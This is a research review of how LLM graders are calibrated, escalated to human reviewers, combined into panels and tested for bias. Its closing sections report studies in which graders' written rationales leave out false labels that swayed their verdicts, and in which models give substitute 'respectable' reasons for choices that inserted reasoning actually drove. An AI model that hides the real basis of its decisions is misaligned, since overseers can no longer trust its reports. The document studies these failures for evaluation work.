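Token probabilities can also improve the grade itself. Suppose the medical grader scores severity from 1 to 4. For one response, it gives 60% probability to a score of 3 and 40% to a 4. For another, it gives 60% to a 3 and 40% to a 1. If the code keeps only the most likely score, both responses get a 3. If it averages the scores, weighted by their probabilities, the responses get 3.4 and 2.2.

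*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that the average of a grader's score distribution beat its most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. The average also worked better in 30 of 40 cases when the grader wrote no reasoning before its verdict. A plausible explanation is that a model puts nearly all its probability on the score its reasoning has just supported, leaving little to average. Evaluators who want both reasoning and a useful distribution should test grading with and without reasoning on their own task.

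The records should keep the distribution of scores, not only the average. A response with a 50% chance of scoring 1 and a 50% chance of scoring 4 averages 2.5, which looks like a mild concern even though the response needs a pharmacist's review.

### Adjusting confidence with human labels

Evaluators can reduce a grader's overconfidence with temperature scaling. They convert each confidence to odds, take the logarithm, divide it by a number $T$ chosen to fit human labels, and convert the result back. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%, and 99% becomes 91%. AUROC doesn't change, because the verdicts stay in the same order of confidence.

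The right adjustment varies between tasks. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 graders on eight tasks, including maths, summarisation and code. When they fitted an adjustment on one task with a similar method, Platt scaling, and applied it to another task, it did harm in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted to just 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%. Most of their graders were small models, and each task had only 40 items.

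Adjusting a grader's probabilities with labels from the right task can still make them worse. Li and colleagues fitted temperatures on small samples for JEV, a commercial model that returns label probabilities and no text. The adjustment improved JEV's probabilities on new items from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, but made them worse on new items from RewardBench and JudgeBench. An evaluator should hold back some labels to check that the adjusted probabilities are better than the originals.

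### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

In selective grading, the evaluator accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to people. Jung and colleagues showed how to choose the threshold $\lambda$ so that, for a new response with grader confidence $c$,

$$P(\text{the verdict agrees with the human label} \mid c \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest rate of disagreement the operator will tolerate. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ allows for an unlucky calibration set.

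The evaluator starts with a strict threshold and counts the calibration verdicts above it that disagree with the human labels. She uses that count to calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. She then lowers the threshold step by step and keeps the last value before the bound exceeds $\alpha$.

In the original check, the medical grader got 26 of its 200 verdicts wrong. Suppose it had also attached a confidence to each verdict, and the operator had set both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 10%.

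| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 85% | 130 | 9 | 6.9% | 10.7% |

She sets the threshold at 90%. Half of the responses go to the pharmacists, including 21 of the 26 that the grader got wrong. The observed error rate alone would have allowed a threshold of 85%, but an observed rate can be low by chance. Jung and colleagues ran a test on summaries with a target of 90% agreement. When they chose GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the observed rate, they met the target in only 48% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Their own method, which used the upper bound and tried two cheaper models before GPT-4-turbo, met the target in 91% of splits and accepted verdicts on 56% of the summaries.

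The method doesn't require well-calibrated confidence, because if the confidence figures are poor, the threshold rises and more cases go to people. It assumes that the calibration responses and the new ones are independent draws from the same population. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation, in which different chatbots had written the two sets of answers, and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. But both sets came from the same collection of user conversations. A retrained medical chatbot that issues many more warnings could be a harder test.

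The guarantee also covers only the average over accepted verdicts, so all five accepted errors in the table could be missed violations. As with raw agreement, a grader that never flags anything can meet the target when violations are rare. The operator should therefore set a separate $\alpha$ for unflagged responses, well below the share of violations.

Accepted responses also tend to be easier. In Jung and colleagues' data, people agreed with each other on 90% of the accepted pairs and 82% of the rejected ones. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that a grader comparing stories agreed with people 92.8% of the time at its highest confidence, but roughly at chance when its confidence was 2 or 3 out of 5. A violation rate based only on accepted verdicts would describe the easier responses, so the operator must include the human labels for the rest.

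Li and colleagues tested a related design in which doubtful verdicts went to GPT-6 Astra instead of people. They used 100 labels to set a threshold for each of two new tasks, then ran the system on 570 new pairs. The system matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 76.1% for JEV alone. But selective grading saves little when the first grader is weak, and the system had to escalate 74% of the pairs. On the easier RewardBench, a similar system escalated only 25%.

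The threshold needs to be chosen using labels from the task being graded. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second grader, a threshold chosen on a mixture of 64 RewardBench pairs and 32 JudgeBench pairs worked on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on JudgeBench by 4.8 points. JEV was also more often confidently wrong when the worse answer was written more elaborately.

In Tavakoli and Zamani's *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (2025), four models rated the clarifying questions that a search engine asks its users, and people reviewed the cases where the models' average confidence was low or their confidence levels differed widely. They report that this reduced human effort by 24% to 45% without a considerable loss of quality. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old.

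None of these systems escalates a mistake made with high confidence. If the medical grader assigns 99% confidence to its verdicts on warnings it has wrongly flagged, no pharmacist will see those errors unless the operator also has a random sample of accepted verdicts checked.

### When several graders agree

A panel of graders won't catch such mistakes if every grader makes them. Suppose three graders each mislabel 10% of responses. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.1% of responses, and about 0.14% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. Now suppose half of each grader's errors are on the same responses, warnings against an overdose that all three mistake for violations. The other errors are still independent. Each grader is as accurate as before, but 5.8% of unanimous verdicts are now wrong.

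Researchers measure this dependence by recording a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one, then correlating the graders' records. If the average correlation between $n$ graders is $\bar\rho$, their average error rate varies by chance about as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent graders. The three medical graders have a correlation of 0.47 and so count as about 1.5. Adding graders with the same correlation can never raise this number above $1/\bar\rho$, which here is about 2.1.

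| Study | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 grader configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority label of 100 people. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Asking the models to reason first raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

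Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used its panel to check product labels for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. But Kohli found almost no difference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the highest correlation in the table among three leading models from different companies. Correlations between leading and small open models averaged only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number to 3.8. But a more independent panel isn't necessarily more accurate, since the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

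Faulty reference labels can inflate these correlations, because good graders all disagree with the same wrong label. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, graders that disagree with 8% of the labels would show a correlation of about 0.6 even if their real mistakes were independent. Li and colleagues had 26 HaluEval answers that both JEV and GPT-6 Astra seemed to get wrong checked by hand, and the evidence did not support the label for 24 of them. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels and saw little change, but they did this for the small models, which were wrong far more often. Some of the 0.56 correlation for the leading models may therefore reflect bad labels.

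Correlated votes also distort significance tests, because ten graders' votes on 100 pairs of answers are not 1,000 independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues treated the votes as independent for one part of RewardBench, they found a significant difference in 79% of samples. Counting each pair once reduced this to 52%.

Disagreement among graders is still a useful warning. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of unanimous items but only 63% of the others. An operator with a panel can therefore send a pharmacist every split verdict, plus a random sample of the unanimous ones to check for errors the graders share.

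## Which biases affect grades, and how are they detected?

Checking unanimous verdicts can reveal that graders share an error, but not what causes it. One possible cause is bias, where a feature irrelevant to the correct grade pushes verdicts in a consistent direction. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish bias from plain error. A grader that accepts "the square root of 36 is 7" has made a plain error if it can't do the calculation, but is biased if it accepts the answer because it is long or sounds confident.

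### Changing one feature at a time

To test for bias, an evaluator makes two versions of each response that differ in one irrelevant feature, has the grader mark both, and counts the verdicts that change in each direction. For example, she could add "This is in line with standard pharmacy guidance" to each of the 200 medical responses from the original check, 50 of which the grader flagged.

| | Flagged with the sentence | Not flagged with the sentence |
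|---|---|---|
| Flagged without it | 33 | 17 |
| Not flagged without it | 5 | 145 |

The flag rate falls from 25% to 19%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this, using only the 22 verdicts that changed. If the added sentence had no consistent effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With $b$ changes in one direction and $c$ in the other, the test statistic is

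$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|17-5|-1)^2}{22} = 5.5$$

A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 2% of the time, so the claim of authority probably protects some responses from a flag. If 11 verdicts had changed in each direction, the grader would be unstable on these responses but not biased. A small test can miss a real bias, because with only ten changed verdicts, even an 8–2 split would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

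The comparison is fair only if the edit leaves the correct grade unchanged. Lengthening a response can add a claim that changes the correct grade. People should therefore check a sample of the pairs without knowing which version is the original.

### Order and length in the 21-grader study

To test for position bias, the evaluator shows the grader each pair of responses in both orders. Norman and colleagues did this on MT-Bench and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The result ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same developer as Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.125. Like Qwen 3 8B, it was highly repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.988. Newer models weren't always less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094.

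This measure captures the net effect of order, as McNemar's test does. If the first position wins in both orders on a share $f_1$ of pairs, the second position does so on a share $f_2$, and there are no ties, position bias is

$$\frac{|f_1 - f_2|}{2}$$

A bias of 0.125 means that at least a quarter of the pairs changed winner when the order changed. A bias near zero doesn't guarantee stable verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the researchers also reported the flip rate, the share of pairs whose winner changed. Its median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the questions are harder. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. Llama's 7.7% is inconsistent with its position bias of 0.057 on MT-Bench, which would require at least 11% of pairs to flip.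 The researchers may have used different pairs for the two measures or treated ties differently.

Norman and colleagues tested for length bias by correlating each grader's verdicts with the difference in length between the two responses. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 graders. They conclude that length bias has become a much smaller problem since 2023, but caution that they used only one grading prompt.

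These correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce values of 0.01 to 0.02. Other evidence suggests there should be a real correlation. Chen, Chen and colleagues reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes with simple predictors trained on surface features such as length and formatting, so graders that agree with those votes on about four fifths of pairs should partly favor the same features. The correlations may be small because the two orders cancelled each other out in the calculation. The result needs to be replicated with another method before evaluators stop testing for length, especially since *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports length bias in three of four graders.

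### Why JudgeBiasBench gives a different picture

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to test how easily an irrelevant feature can make a grader choose the worse answer. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. An LLM rewrote most of the pairs so that the worse answer gained a feature, such as extra length, a citation or more confident wording, and the better answer lost it. To test position bias, the researchers put the worse answer first. They tested 12 features and measured the share of a grader's correct verdicts that became wrong after these changes.

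| Grader | Length | Authority | Confident tone | Position | All 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41.2% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2% | 62.5% | 68.4% | 30.8% | 42.4% |

The researchers conclude that even strong graders remain susceptible to many biases. Prometheus did worst, although its developers had trained it specifically for grading. High accuracy did little to prevent bias either. Two reward models (graders that return only a number) were right on 83.1% and 83.0% of the original pairs, but the features overturned 23.3% of the first one's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the second's. Newer graders have replaced all the models in the table, so these rates are weak evidence about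 current graders.

Both studies found a severe position bias in Qwen 3 8B, but their results on length differ. Its length correlation in the 21-grader study was 0.001, yet in JudgeBiasBench, length overturned 41% of its correct verdicts. This is partly because Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs, in which the longer answer is sometimes better and sometimes worse, while Zhou and colleagues set length against quality in every pair. The JudgeBiasBench test is more relevant when developers train a subject model against the grader, because the model may then learn to write long, confident answers whether or not they are right.

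The JudgeBiasBench rate can also exaggerate bias because it ignores verdicts that change from wrong to right. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 verdicts became wrong and 291 became right, so its accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points, compared with more than 21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. One reward model had a rate of 11.4%, but the difference between the 288 verdicts that became wrong and the 243 that became right was not significant on McNemar's test. A rate of about 10% is therefore not enough to establish bias.

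The study's filtering of pairs could hide bias. After rewriting a pair, the researchers kept it only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had damaged the better answer, but it would also have removed pairs in which the added feature led Gemini to prefer the worse one. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs remained.

### Testing favourable and unfavourable cues

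An evaluator who tests only features that make a response look better can miss a bias. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven graders scored answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, then scored versions with favourable or unfavourable cues. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen 3 14B), depending on the grader. Favourable cues raised scores by an average of at most 0.24 points, even excluding two cues that had backfired.

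The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how misleading it could be to test cues in only one direction. Adding an academic-looking citation changed its average score by only 0.02 points, but the unfavourable authority cue lowered it by 0.79. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points, but a note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered it, by about 0.46. The most effective favourable cue was a claim that the response had been "carefully revised and professionally refined", which added 0.78 points.

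Whether a review note is irrelevant depends on the purpose of the grade. Other reviewers' opinions can be evidence of quality, but an evaluator who wants an independent assessment needs the grader to ignore them.

### Does a grader favour its own text?

A grader that often picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. A win rate can't separate the two, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead estimates the bias as the difference between the score a grader gives its own response and a separate judgement of that response's quality.

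*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven graders compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On maths questions where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen 2.5 72B was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its own answer was usually the correct one.

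Even the 86% doesn't prove that the grader favours its own text, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at grading any solution to it, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Suppose a grader prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one in 40% of cases, and prefers another model's wrong answer to a correct one in 35%. Only the extra 5 percentage points can reflect a preference for its own answers.

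The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. Because these requests have no single right answer, other LLMs judged which response was worse.

| Size of grader (billions of parameters) | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
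| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model was close to guessing, so it chose the worse answer about half the time, whoever had written it. Without the control, this makes it look the most biased. The larger models chose their own worse answers less often than the smallest model did, but more often than they chose other models' worse answers.

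Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In their introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertain grading, but the abstract words this figure differently, so it is less dependable than the finding about significance. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this when they applied their control.

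A grader may show the remaining preference without recognising its own writing. A model that makes a mistake when answering may repeat it when grading, and so mark its own wrong answer as correct. This has the same effect on an evaluation as if the grader had recognised its writing, but hiding the author's name won't prevent it.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Ten graders scored selections made by models. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest raw preference for its own selections, but nearly every other grader also ranked Kimi's among the best. After the researchers controlled for quality and removed two graders that barely distinguished good selections from bad ones, no positive self-preference remained on average. The graders varied widely, so an average near zero could hide a preference in one of them.

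To test whether graders favor models from their own family, evaluators can have graders from each family score responses from every family, without letting any model grade itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses this design. Suppose family A's graders give A's responses 8.0 and B's responses 7.0, while family B's graders give them 7.6 and 7.4. A leads by 1.0 point with its own family's graders but by only 0.2 with B's. Response quality can't explain the 0.8-point difference, because both groups graded the same responses, but the difference doesn't show which family's graders are biased. The paper also reviews earlier work, in which several studies found a preference for related or similar models, including one study that adjusted for quality.

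### Missing a change that should matter

A grader that gives every response the same verdict would pass every test described so far, so an evaluator also needs to test edits that should change the grade. Adding a greeting should not change the medical grader's verdict, but changing "take one tablet" to "take six tablets" should.

In Chen, Chen and colleagues' test of both kinds of edit, the graders judged whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits widened a claim, such as by changing "some" cases to "all", and others made it more certain, such as by removing "may". One language model wrote the edits, and another from a different family checked them. Three people who didn't know which version was the edit then judged whether one sentence claimed more than the other. The researchers used an edit only if the majority's judgment matched its intended effect.

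A grader that changes its verdict at random could appear sensitive to meaning. To prevent this, the researchers asked each grader for numerical scores and chose a cut-off that kept at least 90% of its verdicts the same after irrelevant edits. The table gives averages over the seven graders.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |
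| Different order of clauses | No | 8.4% |
| "Some" becomes "all", or similar | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removal of a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Addition of an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Removal of a hedge such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |

Even the most sensitive grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the meaningful changes, and Llama 4 Scout missed 91%. The gap between wider and more certain claims appeared in every grader, but for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.3 percentage points. An evaluator who wants to penalise overconfident claims would need to test directly whether the grader detects them.

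The study does not show whether length biases the grades. The researchers had planned to include longer versions among the irrelevant edits, but dropped them because the human annotators couldn't agree on whether the extra words changed the claim. The abstract says that asking a model to be accurate affects the two kinds of overstatement in opposite ways, but the researchers had not yet measured this.

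### What happens inside a biased grader

The tests described so far compare only a grader's inputs and verdicts. Xu and colleagues also examined activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text, in three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They compared activations for the same answer with and without a cue, in cases where the cue had clearly changed the score. From the differences, they estimated a pattern of changes in the activations for each bias, called a "direction".

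They then altered the activations during grading. Adding the direction for an unfavourable cue lowered the scores of answers that didn't contain it. Subtracting the direction from answers that did contain the cue brought their scores nearly back to normal. Random changes of the same size had roughly a tenth of the effect, so the result wasn't just due to disturbing the model. Directions for other biases had an intermediate effect, which suggests that different biases partly share a mechanism.

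This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the activations changed the score. It doesn't prove that the model normally relies on this direction alone. The researchers present the technique as a way to study bias rather than remove it.

A simpler use of these directions is to predict which grades an unfavourable cue will lower. On three benchmarks not used for fitting, a predictor based on them had an AUROC of 0.82 for spotting drops of at least one point, compared with 0.63 for an LLM that read only the text. An operator could use such a predictor to choose responses for human review, even if the grader's written explanation never mentions the cue. But this requires access to the grader's activations, which commercial providers generally don't offer.

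### How much the remedies help

The usual remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which this correction raised graders' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%. If the two verdicts conflict, evaluators often record a tie, as Chen, Wei and colleagues did. This prevents position from deciding the winner, but it doesn't identify the better response. With Qwen 3 8B's position bias, at least 38% of pairs would be recorded as ties. Grading in both orders also doubles the number of grading calls.

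Hiding the author's identity is easy and removes any effect of the name. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the label "GPT-2:" lowered scores by an average of 0.38 points out of 10, while "GPT-4:" had almost no effect. But a grader can sometimes recognise its own text without a label, and it can still make the same mistakes that appear in the text. Using a grader from another model family avoids direct self-preference, although models from different families may still make some of the same errors.

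To control for length, an evaluator can fit a statistical model of how the verdict depends on the difference in length between two responses, then estimate the win rate for responses of equal length. Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval in 2024, and the correlation between its model ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the adjustment can also remove real quality differences when an answer is longer because it contains something useful.

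Limiting answer length when building a benchmark can reverse the length bias instead of removing it. RewardBench limited the length of its preferred answers, but Chen, Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a grader that always chose the shorter answer would beat guessing. RM-Bench, which presents each answer in several styles, was harder to exploit. Predictors that used only surface features reached 54.7% on it, compared with 62.4% on RewardBench.

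Developers can also train a grader on examples in which an attractive feature accompanies a worse answer. Zhou and colleagues did this with Qwen 2.5 7B, and the share of correct verdicts that the features overturned fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without these examples reduced it only to 20.7%, so the examples account for most of the gain. However, the grader trained with the examples agreed with the correct labels on JudgeBench slightly less often (49.7%) than the one trained without them (53.4%).

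The trained grader may have learned to penalise the features instead of ignoring them. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs but 77.4% of the altered ones, where most of the added features marked the worse answer. The researchers' two trained reward models showed the same pattern. An evaluator could test this by adding the features to the better answers instead. A grader that penalises confident wording, for example, would start rejecting correct answers because they sound sure, while one that ignores it would be just as accurate on those pairs.

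## Does a grader's written reasoning show why it gave a grade?

Suppose the medical grader flags a reply saying that a double dose is fine, and explains, "The response recommends twice the packet dose." That explanation justifies the flag, but the grader may have flagged the reply because of something else, such as a label saying that an old model wrote it. Now suppose the grader flags "No. Twice the packet dose could damage your liver" and explains, "The response mentions twice the packet dose." Mentioning the dose is a bad reason to flag a warning, but it may be exactly why the grader flagged this one.

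A grader's rationale is faithful if it states what actually influenced the verdict. Whether it is faithful is a separate question from whether it is a sound argument, and both are separate from whether reasoning before the verdict makes the verdict more accurate. Reasoning could improve accuracy even if the text leaves out something that influenced the verdict.

### Accuracy with and without reasoning

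Many models let the user switch long reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the same grader with and without it. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) makes this comparison for GPT-5.6 and the small model Qwen3.5 4B. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes it for Qwen 3 4B on the four parts of RewardBench.

| Grader | Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
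|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | JudgeBench | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | LLMBar (following instructions) | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | JudgeBench | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | RewardBench, reasoning tasks | 77.1% | 96.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B | RewardBench, difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | RewardBench, safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | RewardBench, ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |

Reasoning helps most when the grader has to work out which answer is correct. GPT-5.6's gain on LLMBar was about eight of 419 pairs, which could be chance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found the same pattern in three Qwen 3 models on three benchmarks. The gains were concentrated in maths and coding, and were small and sometimes negative on safety and knowledge questions. In some of the cases that got worse, the reasoning brought in considerations irrelevant to the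 comparison.

A better rubric may help more than reasoning for a check like the dose rule. When Jayarao and colleagues gave Qwen 3 4B a rubric written for the safety tasks, its accuracy without reasoning rose to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% when it reasoned without the rubric. Their main results don't include the rubric and reasoning together, so an evaluator would have to test that combination.

Giving a grader a reference answer can also replace much of the reasoning. Subramanian tested 14 decision models, which, like JEV, return probabilities and write no text. Without a reference, they chose the right answer in 67% to 85% of JudgeBench pairs. With a reference written by GPT-5.6 for each question, 11 of the 14 reached 90% to 93%, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The same reference can be used to grade many responses to a question. For 16 responses, the reference and JEV's verdicts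 together cost about half a cent, compared with eight cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. But a mistake in the reference would affect all 16 verdicts, and on some tasks a reference lowers the grader's score. On RewardBench 2, JEV's score fell from 81.7% to 75.4% when it was given one.

The advantage of written reasoning is less clear in rubric grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM graders that explain each verdict, using nine sets of human-labeled responses. Each decision model was significantly less accurate than the LLM grader in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, and raising the LLM graders' reasoning effort did not change the conclusion. The explanations didn't prevent shared mistakes either. When JEV was wrong and most confident, the LLM graders gave the same wrong verdict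 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

This is weaker evidence for equality than it sounds, because 11 of JEV's 27 comparisons were inconclusive. On one set, a program that gave every response the same score would have beaten JEV and all three LLM graders, so the graders may have tied because none of them used the scale the way the human raters did.

A short explanation may also contribute less to a verdict than long reasoning does. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports an experiment in which graders were told to give only a verdict. On hard items, this made Qwen3-30B's verdicts much less consistent, while some of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved. The experiment measured consistency, not accuracy.

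### False labels that rationales leave out

To test whether a rationale is faithful, researchers need to know something that changed the verdict. They can add a false label to a response, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the label.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as graders on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. One version of the prompt dated the first text 2025 and the second 1950, and another swapped the dates. Other versions labelled the texts as coming from a human, an expert, an LLM or an unknown source.

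The researchers measured the verdict shift rate, which is how much the grader's rate of choosing the first text changes when the labels are swapped. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 of 100 pairs when it was labelled new and in 42 when it was labelled old, a shift of 30 percentage points. They also measured the cue acknowledgement rate, which is the share of rationales that mention the label as a reason for the verdict. It was zero for both graders, both datasets and every label.

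The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but it calculates the net change. The net change is smaller when flips in opposite directions cancel out, as they did in the previous section's pharmacy-guidance test. GPT-4o's 30-point shift therefore means the dates changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts, and none of the rationales for those verdicts mentioned a date.

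A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six graders and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table combines both papers' results for the date labels.

| Grader | ELI5: shift towards "new" | ELI5: rationales that mention the date | LitBench: shift towards "new" | LitBench: rationales that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
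| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 points | 0% | 4 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on the stories, at 71 points, and its rationales never mentioned the date. Labels saying whether the author was educated had similar effects. On LitBench, these labels shifted Qwen3 235B's verdicts by 74 points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 65, but only 13% and 1.5% of their rationales, respectively, mentioned education. Gender labels had no consistent effect.

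The source labels had smaller effects on ELI5. Labeling one answer as human and the other as an LLM's shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 4 points in the first paper and 6 in the second, while labeling them "expert" and "unknown" shifted the verdicts by 18. With 100 pairs, a net shift of 5 points or less can't be significant on McNemar's test, even if every change is in the same direction, so the smallest shifts, including Gemini 2.5 Flash's 4 points in the table, may be noise. Most of GPT-4o's results are identical in the two papers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first for that grader.

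Omitting the date from the rationale is a fault whether or not the date should have affected the grade. A date can be relevant, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated, but a faithful rationale would then include it.

A mention of the label doesn't prove that the label affected the verdict. Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its ELI5 rationales, yet its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. The acknowledgement rate covers every rationale, including those for verdicts that stayed the same, so even a perfectly faithful grader could score well below 100%. A rate calculated only over the verdicts that changed would be more informative. In the pharmacy-guidance test, for example, the evaluator could read the rationales for the 17 responses that lost their flag and count how many mention the added sentence.

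The prompts in these experiments asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict. Asking for the explanation first might make it more faithful. The graders are also old models, so the percentages are poor estimates for current ones.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

When reasoning comes first, it can influence the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) by inserting sentences into the reasoning of three open models. The models were asked to list five items, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, not to grade anything. An inserted sentence might tell the model to avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists without an insertion, but with a plausible insertion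 like this one, it appeared in 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists, 14% of Qwen3 8B's and 7% of Qwen3 235B's.

The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. With plausible insertions, Qwen3 235B gave the inserted reason in 71% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 35% and Qwen3 8B in 14%. Otherwise, the models usually gave another respectable reason, such as wanting to cover several scientific fields. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, they gave it in between 1% and 18% of cases. Training that discourages hateful statements could explain some of that drop, so the plausible insertions are the better guide to grading.

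A grader that reasons at length and then writes a two-sentence rationale could likewise leave part of its reasoning out of the rationale. The reasoning might include "this answer looks dated" while the rationale covers only clarity and completeness. An engineer who has both texts should compare them rather than assume that the rationale summarises the reasoning.

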